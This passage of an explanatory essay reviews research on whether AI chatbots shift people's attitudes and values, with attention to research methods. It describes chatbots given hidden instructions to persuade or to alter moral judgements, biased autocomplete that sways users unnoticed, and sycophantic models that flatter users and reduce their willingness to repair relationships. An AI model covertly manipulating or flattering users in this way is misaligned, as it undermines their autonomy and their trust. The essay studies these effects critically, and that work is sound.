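None of these baselines includes a person making the same case. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that did include one, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders. The average difference was g = 0.02, where g is a difference in SD units with a small correction for sample size. On average, the models persuaded about as well as the humans did, so the small difference doesn't mean that the models failed to persuade anyone.

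The studies behind this average disagreed a lot, and chance doesn't explain about three quarters of the variation in their results. The evidence is also dated, because the search ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and almost half of the participants came from two experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than the human experts. For current models, g = 0.02 is probably too low.

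Even if the meta-analysis were still right, the valley's AI could still have made a difference, because the meta-analysis compares how well two persuaders do once they have someone's attention and leaves out how many people each reaches. A town might have a handful of campaigners with an interest in the reservoir, and most people would never have met one. For those people the realistic baseline is no conversation at all, so the whole effect of the conversation is due to the AI.

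Without a chatbot, people would often have seen an advertisement instead. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so replacing advertisements with persuasive chatbots could add a good deal of influence even if chatbots are no more persuasive than people.

### Outside a paid survey

Every effect in the table is for people who had a conversation, so the average effect on a whole town would be smaller. If one resident in ten had a conversation like those on the 707 issues, the town's average opinion would move by 0.94 points out of 100, and by less than 0.4 a month later. The models were also told to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually aren't. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, the persuasion was hidden in everyday use and often never came up, and the effect was about a tenth as large as that of one open conversation.

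Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and they regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the ones people are least willing to have in their own time. Participants continued for seven turns when two were enough to earn the payment, which suggests some real interest. In ordinary life, though, people can close the chat, and they also hear opposing arguments.

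Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered to please them. People in the voting experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). If participants were only trying to please, announcing the AI's aim should make the effect larger. In *Just the Facts*, the announcement made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points when the aim was announced, and the best estimate was that the announcement weakened the effect slightly. The variant without facts is stronger evidence against this explanation, because its participants had much the same reason to please the researchers but moved much less. Politeness may still account for some of the immediate change, and it could be part of what disappears within a month.

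Few participants dropped out during the conversations. In the 707-issue experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% left after assignment without giving a final rating, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues filled the gaps with those people's first ratings, which assumes the conversation had no effect on them, and their main results held. Follow-ups lose more people. In the American voting experiment, 16% didn't return. When Lin and colleagues assumed that the effect had vanished completely in everyone who didn't return, their estimate of how much of the effect persisted fell from about a third to a quarter. This adjustment doesn't account for random fluctuation in the other participants' answers.

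### Are attitude effects an upper limit for values?

Nine minutes of determined argument moved attitudes to one policy by 9 points, and most of that change was gone within a month. A general value such as security might move less, but these results don't establish that.

The evidence suggests that one persuasive conversation is less likely to change people's values than their views on a policy. The effects were smaller for US presidential candidates than for policies, which fits the idea that familiar and settled judgements are harder to change. Values are more general than either, and the panel studies of attitudes and values found that most changes between surveys were temporary. The models also persuaded mainly through facts, which can change what someone thinks of a policy without changing her values.

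As a strict limit, however, the argument fails. Suppose a person's attitude depends on a belief and a value in a simple way, with all three measured in SD units:

change in attitude = b × change in belief + c × change in value

Here b and c measure how strongly the attitude responds to the belief and to the value. Suppose c is 0.2 and the assistant moves the attitude by 0.1 SD. If the belief did not change, the value must have moved by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 SD. A small effect on an attitude puts a tight limit on the change in a value only if the attitude depends heavily on that value, and usually nobody has measured how heavily it does.

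The petition experiments show that the effect on attitudes isn't always an upper limit for effects on other outcomes. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 SD, while signatures rose by 19.7 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome such as signing can't have an SD of more than 0.5, so the rise in signatures was at least 0.39 SD, more than twice the effect on attitudes. Values aren't actions, but the example shows that one outcome can change a lot while a closely related one hardly changes.

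The models also argued about one policy at a time, and none was asked to make people care more about security in general. By contrast, an assistant that mentions safety whenever someone asks about water, travel or money might barely change any one attitude, yet promote the same value every time. It is unknown whether repeated mentions have a cumulative effect, though Velez and colleagues saw no sign of one for one attitude over eight weeks. Some causes of value change, such as losing a job to the AI, also involve no persuasion.

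A single conversation probably changes a value less than an attitude, mostly because it seems to persuade through facts. Even if it changed both equally, the effect would be modest. The open conversation in the trial by Velez and colleagues moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, which would be 0.29 points on the valley's security scale. If 40% of that remained a month later, the rise would be about 0.12 points. One such conversation with every resident in town would then account for less than a quarter of the 0.5-point rise the fishers blame on the assistant.

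## What ordinary AI use does to values

Unlike the chatbots in those experiments, the valley's assistant hasn't been told to persuade anyone, and the fishers are complaining about a change in values. Few experiments come close to that situation. Some measure values or moral judgements, and others study AI that isn't trying to win an argument. Only one of the experiments below used both an AI that takes no side and a standard values questionnaire.

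### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

In that experiment, Rahman and colleagues asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city their partner liked. An 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. A 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for half the rent and most of a younger sibling's care.

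Participants considered the dilemmas one at a time, in varying order. After each, they wrote their advice and answered a different third of the 57-portrait values questionnaire. Only the second round included AI. In that round, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed all three models to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same chat window. The text restated the considerations in the dilemma, and the researchers had compiled it from the same three models' answers.

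The main outcome was how much people prioritized personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) over social values (conservation and self-transcendence).

Everyone started slightly on the social side. After the conversation, ChatGPT users had moved 0.43 points further towards personal values than the readers had (0.51 SD), Claude users 0.38 (0.46 SD) and Gemini users 0.31 (0.37 SD). The differences between the three models could be due to chance. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement (achievement and power). Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but the raw scores changed little, so people did not report caring much less about others.

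On the next dilemma, which both groups answered without AI, the gap between chatters and readers was between −0.06 and 0.08 points, depending on the model. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. With 50 people per group, each has a margin of error of about 0.26 points, so the study could have missed a modest remaining effect. The gap closed because the chatters' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the readers' rose by 0.11. Both groups ended up a little more focused on personal values than when they started, perhaps because three rounds of advising people torn between themselves and their families has that effect even without AI.

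This looks like a change in what people were thinking about, not in their values. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing a stranger's career has achievement in mind when they answer the questionnaire. A value guides choices across many situations, and this shift had largely gone by the next situation. Rahman and colleagues interpret it similarly, distinguishing the values active during a judgement from a person's broader hierarchy of values, which changes over years.

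It is less clear that the AI's own leanings were responsible. Rahman and colleagues suggest that commercial models favour the individualist values of Western societies and pass some of that on. People shifted the same way with three models, which fits this explanation. But the chatters also spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the readers did, so any longer discussion of these dilemmas might have had the same effect. Adding a group that discussed the dilemma with another person, or made notes on it for ten minutes, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

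A temporary shift in values can do lasting damage if it comes just before a decision. People often consult an AI at that point, and the values active then are the most likely to shape what they decide. Similarly, if the town ran its values survey inside the assistant, straight after a chat, the survey would record whatever the chat had brought to mind.

Not every brief intervention wears off this fast. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier 30-minute exercise, meant to make people care more about others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. One change in their own experiment appeared late. By the third round, the chatters varied less than the readers in how pronounced their priorities were. Part of that difference arose because the readers had become more varied, so the finding needs a second experiment before anyone relies on it.

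### A claim of lasting change in moral values

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

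The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a side at random.

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and two weeks later the shift was, if anything, slightly larger. Ratings of the control acts hardly changed, going from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Teng and colleagues conclude that brief conversations can change core moral values and that the effect may strengthen with time.

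But the chatbot always argued in the direction that regression to the mean would have moved the rating anyway. The average for the control acts doesn't show this regression, because high first ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and these changes cancel out.

The regression formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. If the chatbot had no effect and ratings two weeks apart correlate at r = 0.6, acts that first scored 7.48 should later average 5.58 + 0.6 × (7.48 − 5.58) = 6.72, where 5.58 is the control acts' first average, used as the mean. The table compares such predictions with the published results. The second row uses a control average of 5.40 because only 26 returning participants had given any rating that led the chatbot to argue for strictness.

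| Chatbot argued for | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later | Regression alone, r = 0.6 | Regression alone, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 6.72 | 7.10 |
| Strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 4.08 | 3.63 |

With r = 0.6, regression to the mean alone would produce slightly more than the observed move towards leniency and 60% of the observed move towards strictness. With r = 0.8, it would produce a little over half of the move towards leniency and 30% of the move towards strictness. These figures are rough because the true correlation is unknown and the acts under discussion may not have had the same average as the control acts. Still, a large part of the two-week result could have appeared even if every conversation had been about cats.

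Teng and colleagues anticipated this objection. In a supplementary analysis, they split the control acts by whether their first ratings were above or below 5, and compared each set with the acts the chatbot had argued about. Right after the conversation, only the ratings of the discussed acts had changed. This is good evidence that the immediate effect is real. Regression to the mean should be weak after five minutes, because people still remember their first answer.

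Over the next two weeks, however, ratings of the high-rated control acts fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. This narrowed the difference between discussed and control acts. Because a lasting effect would preserve that difference, the result is evidence against Teng and colleagues' conclusion that the persuasion lasted. Ratings of the low-rated control acts also rose, though not significantly. Testing whether the persuasion lasted requires comparing first ratings with two-week ratings, for discussed and control acts that started at the same level, but the supplementary analysis tests only the two intervals separately.

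Even a lasting effect would not have shown that values changed. A judgement of how wrong it is for a teacher to use a ruler is an attitude rather than a value, because it concerns one particular act. If participants' general views of authority or harm had shifted, their related answers should have shifted too, but their views on how severely to punish the same people changed only weakly and inconsistently. In a better test, the chatbot would argue for strictness about some acts, and participants would then judge others it had never mentioned.

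### Influence without an argument

An AI can also influence people without debating them. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the opinions people reported afterwards leaned the same way.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended this to topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the position built into the assistant. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Scientific American reports that the shift also appeared among people who used none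 of the suggested text. Seeing a suggestion may therefore be enough to change attitudes, although people who reject every suggestion are not a random sample of writers.

A study of history summaries comes closer to ordinary use than these deliberately biased assistants do, because it included AI summaries written without any instruction to take a side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's account, and others read one by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for either a plain summary or one with a liberal or conservative slant. All versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on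 related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, plain | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

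The plain summary had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. The baseline was Wikipedia, though, so part of the 0.14 SD difference could come from Wikipedia making its readers more conservative.

The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told Dolan that summaries of the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have had no effect, because people already hold firm views about them (*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, 2026). Karell also thinks that small effects might add up over many uses, but the experiment did not test this. Most townspeople's views on water management are probably less firm, as they would be on the Seattle strike, so the assistant's description of the valley's past droughts could influence those views even if every figure in it is right.

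None of these studies lasted more than one session. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial by Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a survey the user had filled in beforehand.

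Personalization made little difference to most outcomes, including how close people felt to the chatbot. The larger changes occurred in all three groups. After five days, people found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from a chatbot, and especially to share intimate information with one. These are views about how people in general should behave, which are closer to values than an opinion on one policy is. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that using one caused these changes.

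The comparisons between versions are more reliable because the researchers assigned users to versions at random, and some of the results were unexpected. Users of both personalized versions were slightly less willing than other users to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable (by 0.23 and 0.16 SD). Users of the version with the survey profile were also more comfortable asking human experts for advice than users of the ordinary chatbot (by 0.29 SD). Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot with a profile of its user feels more like a machine and so replaces people less easily.

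On the first day, users of the version with a memory were already less inclined to take its advice, although it had nothing to remember yet. Its written instructions differed from the ordinary chatbot's from the start, so the apparent effect of "personalization" may come partly from those instructions rather than memory.

### When the AI takes the user's side

So far the AI has pushed everyone who used a given version in one direction, or towards the middle. A sycophantic AI, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily, could push people apart. Suppose half the valley scores 3.5 on security and the other half 4.5, and the assistant tells each half that its views are right. If the scores become 3.3 and 4.7, the average is still 4.0. A study that looked only at the average would find no effect, even though everyone's score had changed.

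AI models tend to side with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain these effects.

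Because these differences are between two chatbots, part of the one-point gap may come from criticism that lowered people's conviction. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four divisive political topics, including gun control and abortion. The main finding, stated in the title, seems to depend on models explicitly told to agree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that standard models had no effect in those experiments.

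In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, about 1,500 Americans each faced ten out of 30 decisions. Several involved moral trade-offs, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an AI for about three minutes before making some decisions, and made the others straight away without AI. The AI was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

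Chatting with AI still brought people's choices closer together. Those who leaned towards a higher number chose 0.11 SD lower if they chatted with AI than if they decided without it, and those who leaned towards a lower number chose 0.10 SD higher. If equal numbers of people lean each way, these shifts nearly cancel out, and the average effect is (−0.113 + 0.103) / 2, or −0.005 SD. Regression to the mean can't explain the shifts, because people who decided without AI had stated their leanings in the same way.

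Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a prediction, 82% wrongly predicted that the chats would drive people apart. The chats may have brought people closer together because even a flattering AI brings up facts and objections that people had overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore does push people apart, but at its usual strength the information in the conversation outweighed it. The pattern was the same for moral decisions as for others, but these were choices in small tasks, and nobody measured the participants' values.

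Opposite changes in values are a problem for the valley mainly because the town may move one way and the fishers the other. If the assistant agreed with each user, it could make the town more concerned about security and the fishers more concerned about the river without changing the valley's average. Agreement would then be harder to reach. An assistant like the ordinary one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment might instead make agreement easier.

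A randomized trial can detect such movements if researchers divide both groups by their first answers. They need the comparison with non-users because regression to the mean also changes scores. Suppose two sets of residents have first scores of 3.5 and 4.5, and the correlation between surveys is 0.6. Regression to the mean alone would shrink the gap from 1.0 to 0.6. If the gap among AI users shrinks only to 0.8, the AI has pushed them 0.2 points further apart than they would otherwise have been, even though the gap narrowed.

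### Whether people notice

The townspeople may be sincere but wrong when they say that the drought, not the assistant, changed their views. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most people did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own attitudes had moved. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people before or after they wrote didn't help.

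Flattery may be even harder to spot, because it feels like good advice. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more. In one experiment, an answer had the same influence whether the researchers told participants it came from a person or an AI, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect anyone.

Other claims about awareness have weaker evidence. Teng and colleagues say their participants remained unaware of the attempt to persuade them, but they infer this from ratings of how likeable and convincing the two chatbots were. Someone can find a chatbot likeable and still know that it is trying to persuade them. Rahman and colleagues found no clear link between how favourably people rated the AI and how much their priorities changed, but this is also weak evidence about whether people noticed the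 change.

People also sometimes notice influence. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, users of the chatbot with the hidden instruction were somewhat more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them. Conlon and Schwardmann think that many users expect an AI to agree with them and so discount its praise. As evidence, they found more convergence among people who use AI at least weekly than among those who use it less.

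Residents' answers about whether the assistant changed them would therefore mostly reflect their opinion of it. Those who worry about AI may report influence that never happened, and those who like it may deny real influence.

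## Comparing users with non-users outside experiments

The valley didn't assign access to its assistant by lottery, and its residents can't reliably say what changed them. But it has survey scores from people who chose to use the assistant and people who didn't. Comparing the two groups in a single survey can't even show whether the AI use or the difference in values came first. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges that in its analysis of how US adults view AI, using AI may shape people's attitudes, or their attitudes may lead them to use it.

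### Difference-in-differences

With two surveys, researchers can compare how much each group changed. This method is called difference-in-differences:

estimate = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Each term is a group's average score. Suppose only one of the valley's two phone companies had put the assistant on its customers' phones.

| Average security score | First survey | Second survey | Change |
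|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with the assistant | 4.1 | 4.6 | +0.5 |
| Customers without it | 3.9 | 4.2 | +0.3 |

The estimate is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points. The subtraction removes the gap of 0.2 in the first survey and the effect of a drought that affects both groups equally. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant the first company's customers would also have risen by 0.3. Nobody can check this directly, because those customers did have the assistant.

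Parallel trends are easier to believe when a phone company made the choice than when residents made it themselves. People who are already changing may take up AI sooner. A resident who has started to worry about water opens the assistant because she is worried, and her score might have kept rising without it. In general,

estimate = effect on users + (users' change without AI − non-users' change)

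For the four residents from the start, this gives 0.6 = 0.2 + (0.6 − 0.2), so the drought's unequal effect accounts for two thirds of the estimate.

Earlier surveys can expose some of this bias. Suppose the valley's surveys had begun two years sooner and showed that, before the assistant arrived, Ana and Ben's average rose from 4.0 to 4.2 while Carla and Dev's stayed at 3.8. The gap was already growing by 0.2 every two years. Subtracting that from 0.6 leaves 0.4, which is still twice the true effect because the drought made the gap grow faster.

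Events can also change what people use an AI for. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most political conversations with chatbots are practical, but the share in which people express political positions responds most to a high-profile election result. Similarly, a drought could lead a resident who uses an AI to check water levels to start discussing her fears with it, so that her exposure to the AI and her values change together.

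### A polarised forum

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) applied difference-in-differences to almost 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, on 30 November 2022, so they used the previous year as the comparison. They measured how comments changed from autumn 2022 to the following winter and subtracted the change between the same seasons a year earlier.

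Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning commenters moved 0.003 further in the liberal direction, and those by conservative-leaning commenters moved about 0.003 in the conservative direction. They say a shift of this size would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They found no similar polarisation when they repeated the analysis with other dates in place of the launch date, including one close to the 2022 midterm elections.

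Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, however. Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, which includes the autumn of the comparison year. Some authors will have counted as liberal only because of a few unusually liberal comments in those months, and their comments that winter would tend to move back towards the centre. In 2022–23, both seasons came after the classification, so there would be no such movement. Suppose liberal-leaning authors averaged −0.010 in the autumn of 2021 and −0.007 in the other three seasons. The estimate would be

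[−0.007 − (−0.007)] − [−0.007 − (−0.010)] = −0.003

This looks like a shift to the left after ChatGPT's launch, although nobody changed. The problem should be worst for authors with few comments, and their shifts were the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that these authors relied more on AI, because their comments also became longer and more predictable. Both explanations could be partly right. Testing other launch dates doesn't distinguish between them, because the false shift depends on when the classification period ended.

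Wang and colleagues stress that the shift, even if real, is in what people posted and doesn't show that their beliefs changed. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's reply may hold the same views as before.

### Matching similar people

Researchers can also pair each user with a non-user of the same age, education and occupation, or adjust for these characteristics statistically. This can change the result. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats in a US workforce survey reported frequent AI use in early 2026, compared with 25% of Republicans. The gap became statistically insignificant when they controlled for education, and it reversed when they added occupation and industry. Researchers who compared the politics of users and non-users without these controls could easily mistake the effects of schooling and jobs for effects of AI.

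Matching can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured, and it works poorly for those measured with a lot of noise. Pairing people with the same first security score seems an obvious precaution, but it can create a difference of its own. Suppose future users average 4.2 and future non-users 3.8, with a correlation of 0.6 between surveys in each group. Now take a user and a non-user who both scored 4.0. The user is below her group's average and the non-user is above his, so each will tend to move back towards it:

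user: 4.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 4.08
non-user: 3.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 3.92

Such pairs will differ by 0.16 points in the second survey even if the assistant has no effect. Matching on the average of several earlier surveys would reduce this error.

Comparing the same people at different times removes the effect of stable differences between them. Jackson, Yam and colleagues did this in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), one of the few non-experimental studies to link AI with something close to a value. They used surveys of 69,021 New Zealanders between 2009 and 2020, and estimated each person's exposure to AI from how important programming was in their occupation. People in more exposed occupations were less likely to believe in God, but less religious people may also be more likely to become programmers.

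Jackson and colleagues therefore separated the two kinds of comparison for the 5,542 people who had answered at least six surveys. Higher exposure was associated with 7% lower odds of belief between different people and 2% lower odds within the same person over time. The second figure is better evidence, but someone who takes up programming work may also move to a new city and make new friends, which could also affect their beliefs. Programming is also a crude measure of contact with AI, and the surveys ended before ChatGPT existed.

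In their experiment, participants who read about advances in AI reported less religious conviction than those who read about other scientific advances. This experiment has a different weakness because it relied on participants to judge how each advance affected their conviction, and people are often poor judges of what influences them.

### Loneliness and chatbots

AI use can change people, and what people are already like can affect whether they use AI. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 26% to 30% of respondents in each survey had used chatbots in the previous four months for social purposes,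 such as companionship or advice on life decisions.

Repeated surveys let researchers test each direction separately. In the simplest version, they estimate two equations:

isolation now = a × isolation before + b × chatbot use before
chatbot use now = c × chatbot use before + d × isolation before

When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, they found evidence that people who used chatbots more became more isolated than their earlier isolation would predict. They also found evidence that isolated people went on to use chatbots more. Comparing users with non-users in any one survey would have mixed these two patterns.

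With a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found only one of the two links. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a more stable self-image, which chatbots are less likely to reshape. If so, values may also be hard for chatbots to change. Chance may also partly explain the result for the single question, and they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

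One change can come before another without causing it. *The longitudinal relationship between subjective exercise experience and physical exercise* explains that traditional models of this type can confuse differences between people with changes within a person. If some people are always lonelier and always use chatbots more, both b and d can be positive even though neither loneliness nor chatbot use affects the other. Measuring how far each person departs from their own usual level avoids this, but an illness could still raise both loneliness and chatbot use. Hedrih reports that major life events did not predict more chatbot use, which makes some explanations of this kind less likely. Dropout is also a concern, since only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

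A randomized experiment by Dunn and colleagues fits the idea that chatbots are a weak remedy for loneliness. The researchers assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a random fellow student or write in a journal, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

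### Accidents of access

Comparisons of users with non-users are more convincing when something other than people's own inclinations determines who gets an AI. Economists call that factor an instrument if it changes people's use of AI, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects their values only through that use. A random invitation to use an AI is close to ideal, and differences in phone signal might serve as a natural substitute.

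Suppose 60% of residents use the assistant in streets with a good signal and 40% in streets with a poor one. Residents' average security scores are 4.44 in the good-signal streets and 4.40 in the others. As with the invitations, dividing the difference in scores by the difference in use gives the effect on people whose use depends on the signal, 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 points. But the division magnifies any error. If people in the good-signal streets would have scored 0.02 higher anyway, the estimate is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 points too high, and the true effect is 0.10 points.

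Researchers have studied older media by using the fact that some places had access when others did not. Fox News, a conservative television channel, launched in the United States in October 1996. By 2000, local cable companies carried it in about a fifth of towns, and neighbouring towns often got it in different years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where the channel was available.

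The comparison is credible because the towns that got Fox News had not been moving towards the Republicans faster than other towns before the channel existed. Simpler comparisons would have exaggerated the effect. The Republican vote share rose by 3.5 points overall between 1996 and 2000, mostly for other reasons. About 38% of the channel's audience were Republicans, compared with 26% of everyone else, but many of those viewers were probably Republicans before they started watching.

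DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated what share of non-Republican viewers the channel had persuaded to vote Republican. They got 3% to 8% when they counted anyone who recalled watching in the past week as a viewer, and 11% to 28% when they counted only people who had recorded at least half an hour in a viewing diary. The effect on votes was the same in both calculations, but the stricter definition divided it among fewer people. Researchers who estimate an effect per AI user must also choose a definition, since "user" could mean someone who has tried a chatbot once or someone who talks to it every day.

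The channel also raised the Republican vote in Senate races, most of which it did not cover directly. DellaVigna and Kaplan take this as a sign of a general ideological shift. Such a shift is closer to a change in values than a new opinion of one candidate would be.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied a subject closer still to values, following individuals in rural India for three years as cable television arrived. After it arrived, people were less likely to say that domestic violence against women was acceptable, and their preference for sons weakened. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare the size of some effects to that of about five years of education. They argue that differences in earlier trends do not explain the results.

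A reanalysis, *All you need is cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2019), mostly reproduced these findings. However, it found no effect on uneducated women, and the effect on tolerance of violence was smaller when it combined the survey questions in a way better grounded in theory. The survey answers may also overstate how much people's values changed, because viewers could have learned from television which answers outsiders approve of.

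### Bans and staggered launches

Researchers have rarely used such methods to study AI's effect on attitudes or values, and no study of this kind seems to have used a standard values questionnaire. Existing studies mostly measure work, writing or speech, but they are still useful for identifying which accidental differences in access to AI make good comparisons.

On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The ban affected keen and reluctant users on the same day, so the comparison avoids the problem that people inclined to change take up AI first. Developers in the three countries may still have differed in other ways.

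The bigger difficulty was that many Italians got round the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output dropped sizeably but soon recovered, and attributed the recovery to users regaining access. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the share of Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy during the first working week. Even if everyone obeyed it, a temporary ban would provide little evidence about values, because the effects of AI use may persist after it stops, and an outage lasting a few hours would provide even less.

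Staggered launches avoid this last problem because they let researchers compare people who have started using an AI with people who haven't yet. In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that petitions in these countries had followed similar trends before the tool arrived. Access made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions 23% more similar to one another. Access did not help petitions attract comments or signatures.

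These are effects of access to the tool. Corpus and colleagues could observe access but could only estimate use. They believe that people wrote more than half of the petitions with the tool's help when it was available. Writers in every country could also use other chatbots, so the estimated effects are of adding the tool to the AI they already had. A staggered launch of the valley's assistant could be studied the same way if the organisers surveyed residents' values, although 11 weeks would probably be too short.

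### Building a comparison town

Sometimes no single place makes a good comparison. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several unexposed places, with weights chosen so that the average follows the exposed place closely before the exposure begins. If the weights are wⱼ and add up to 1,

effect at time t = Y(exposed place, t) − Σⱼ wⱼ Y(place j, t)

Suppose two towns outside the valley had the same drought but no assistant. Their security scores were 3.8 and 4.2 in the first survey, and 4.3 and 4.5 in the second. Weighting each town by 0.5 produces a synthetic town that starts at 4.0, like the valley's town, and rises to 4.4. The valley's town rose to 4.5, so the assistant's estimated effect is 0.1 points.

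The synthetic town is convincing only if it follows the real one through several earlier surveys, because many combinations of towns could match a single score. Researchers can also pretend that each unexposed town received the assistant and calculate its "effect" in the same way. If many of these false effects are as large as 0.1, the effect found in the exposed town could be due to chance. Corpus and colleagues confirmed their findings with a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India to the comparison countries.

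### What the users saw

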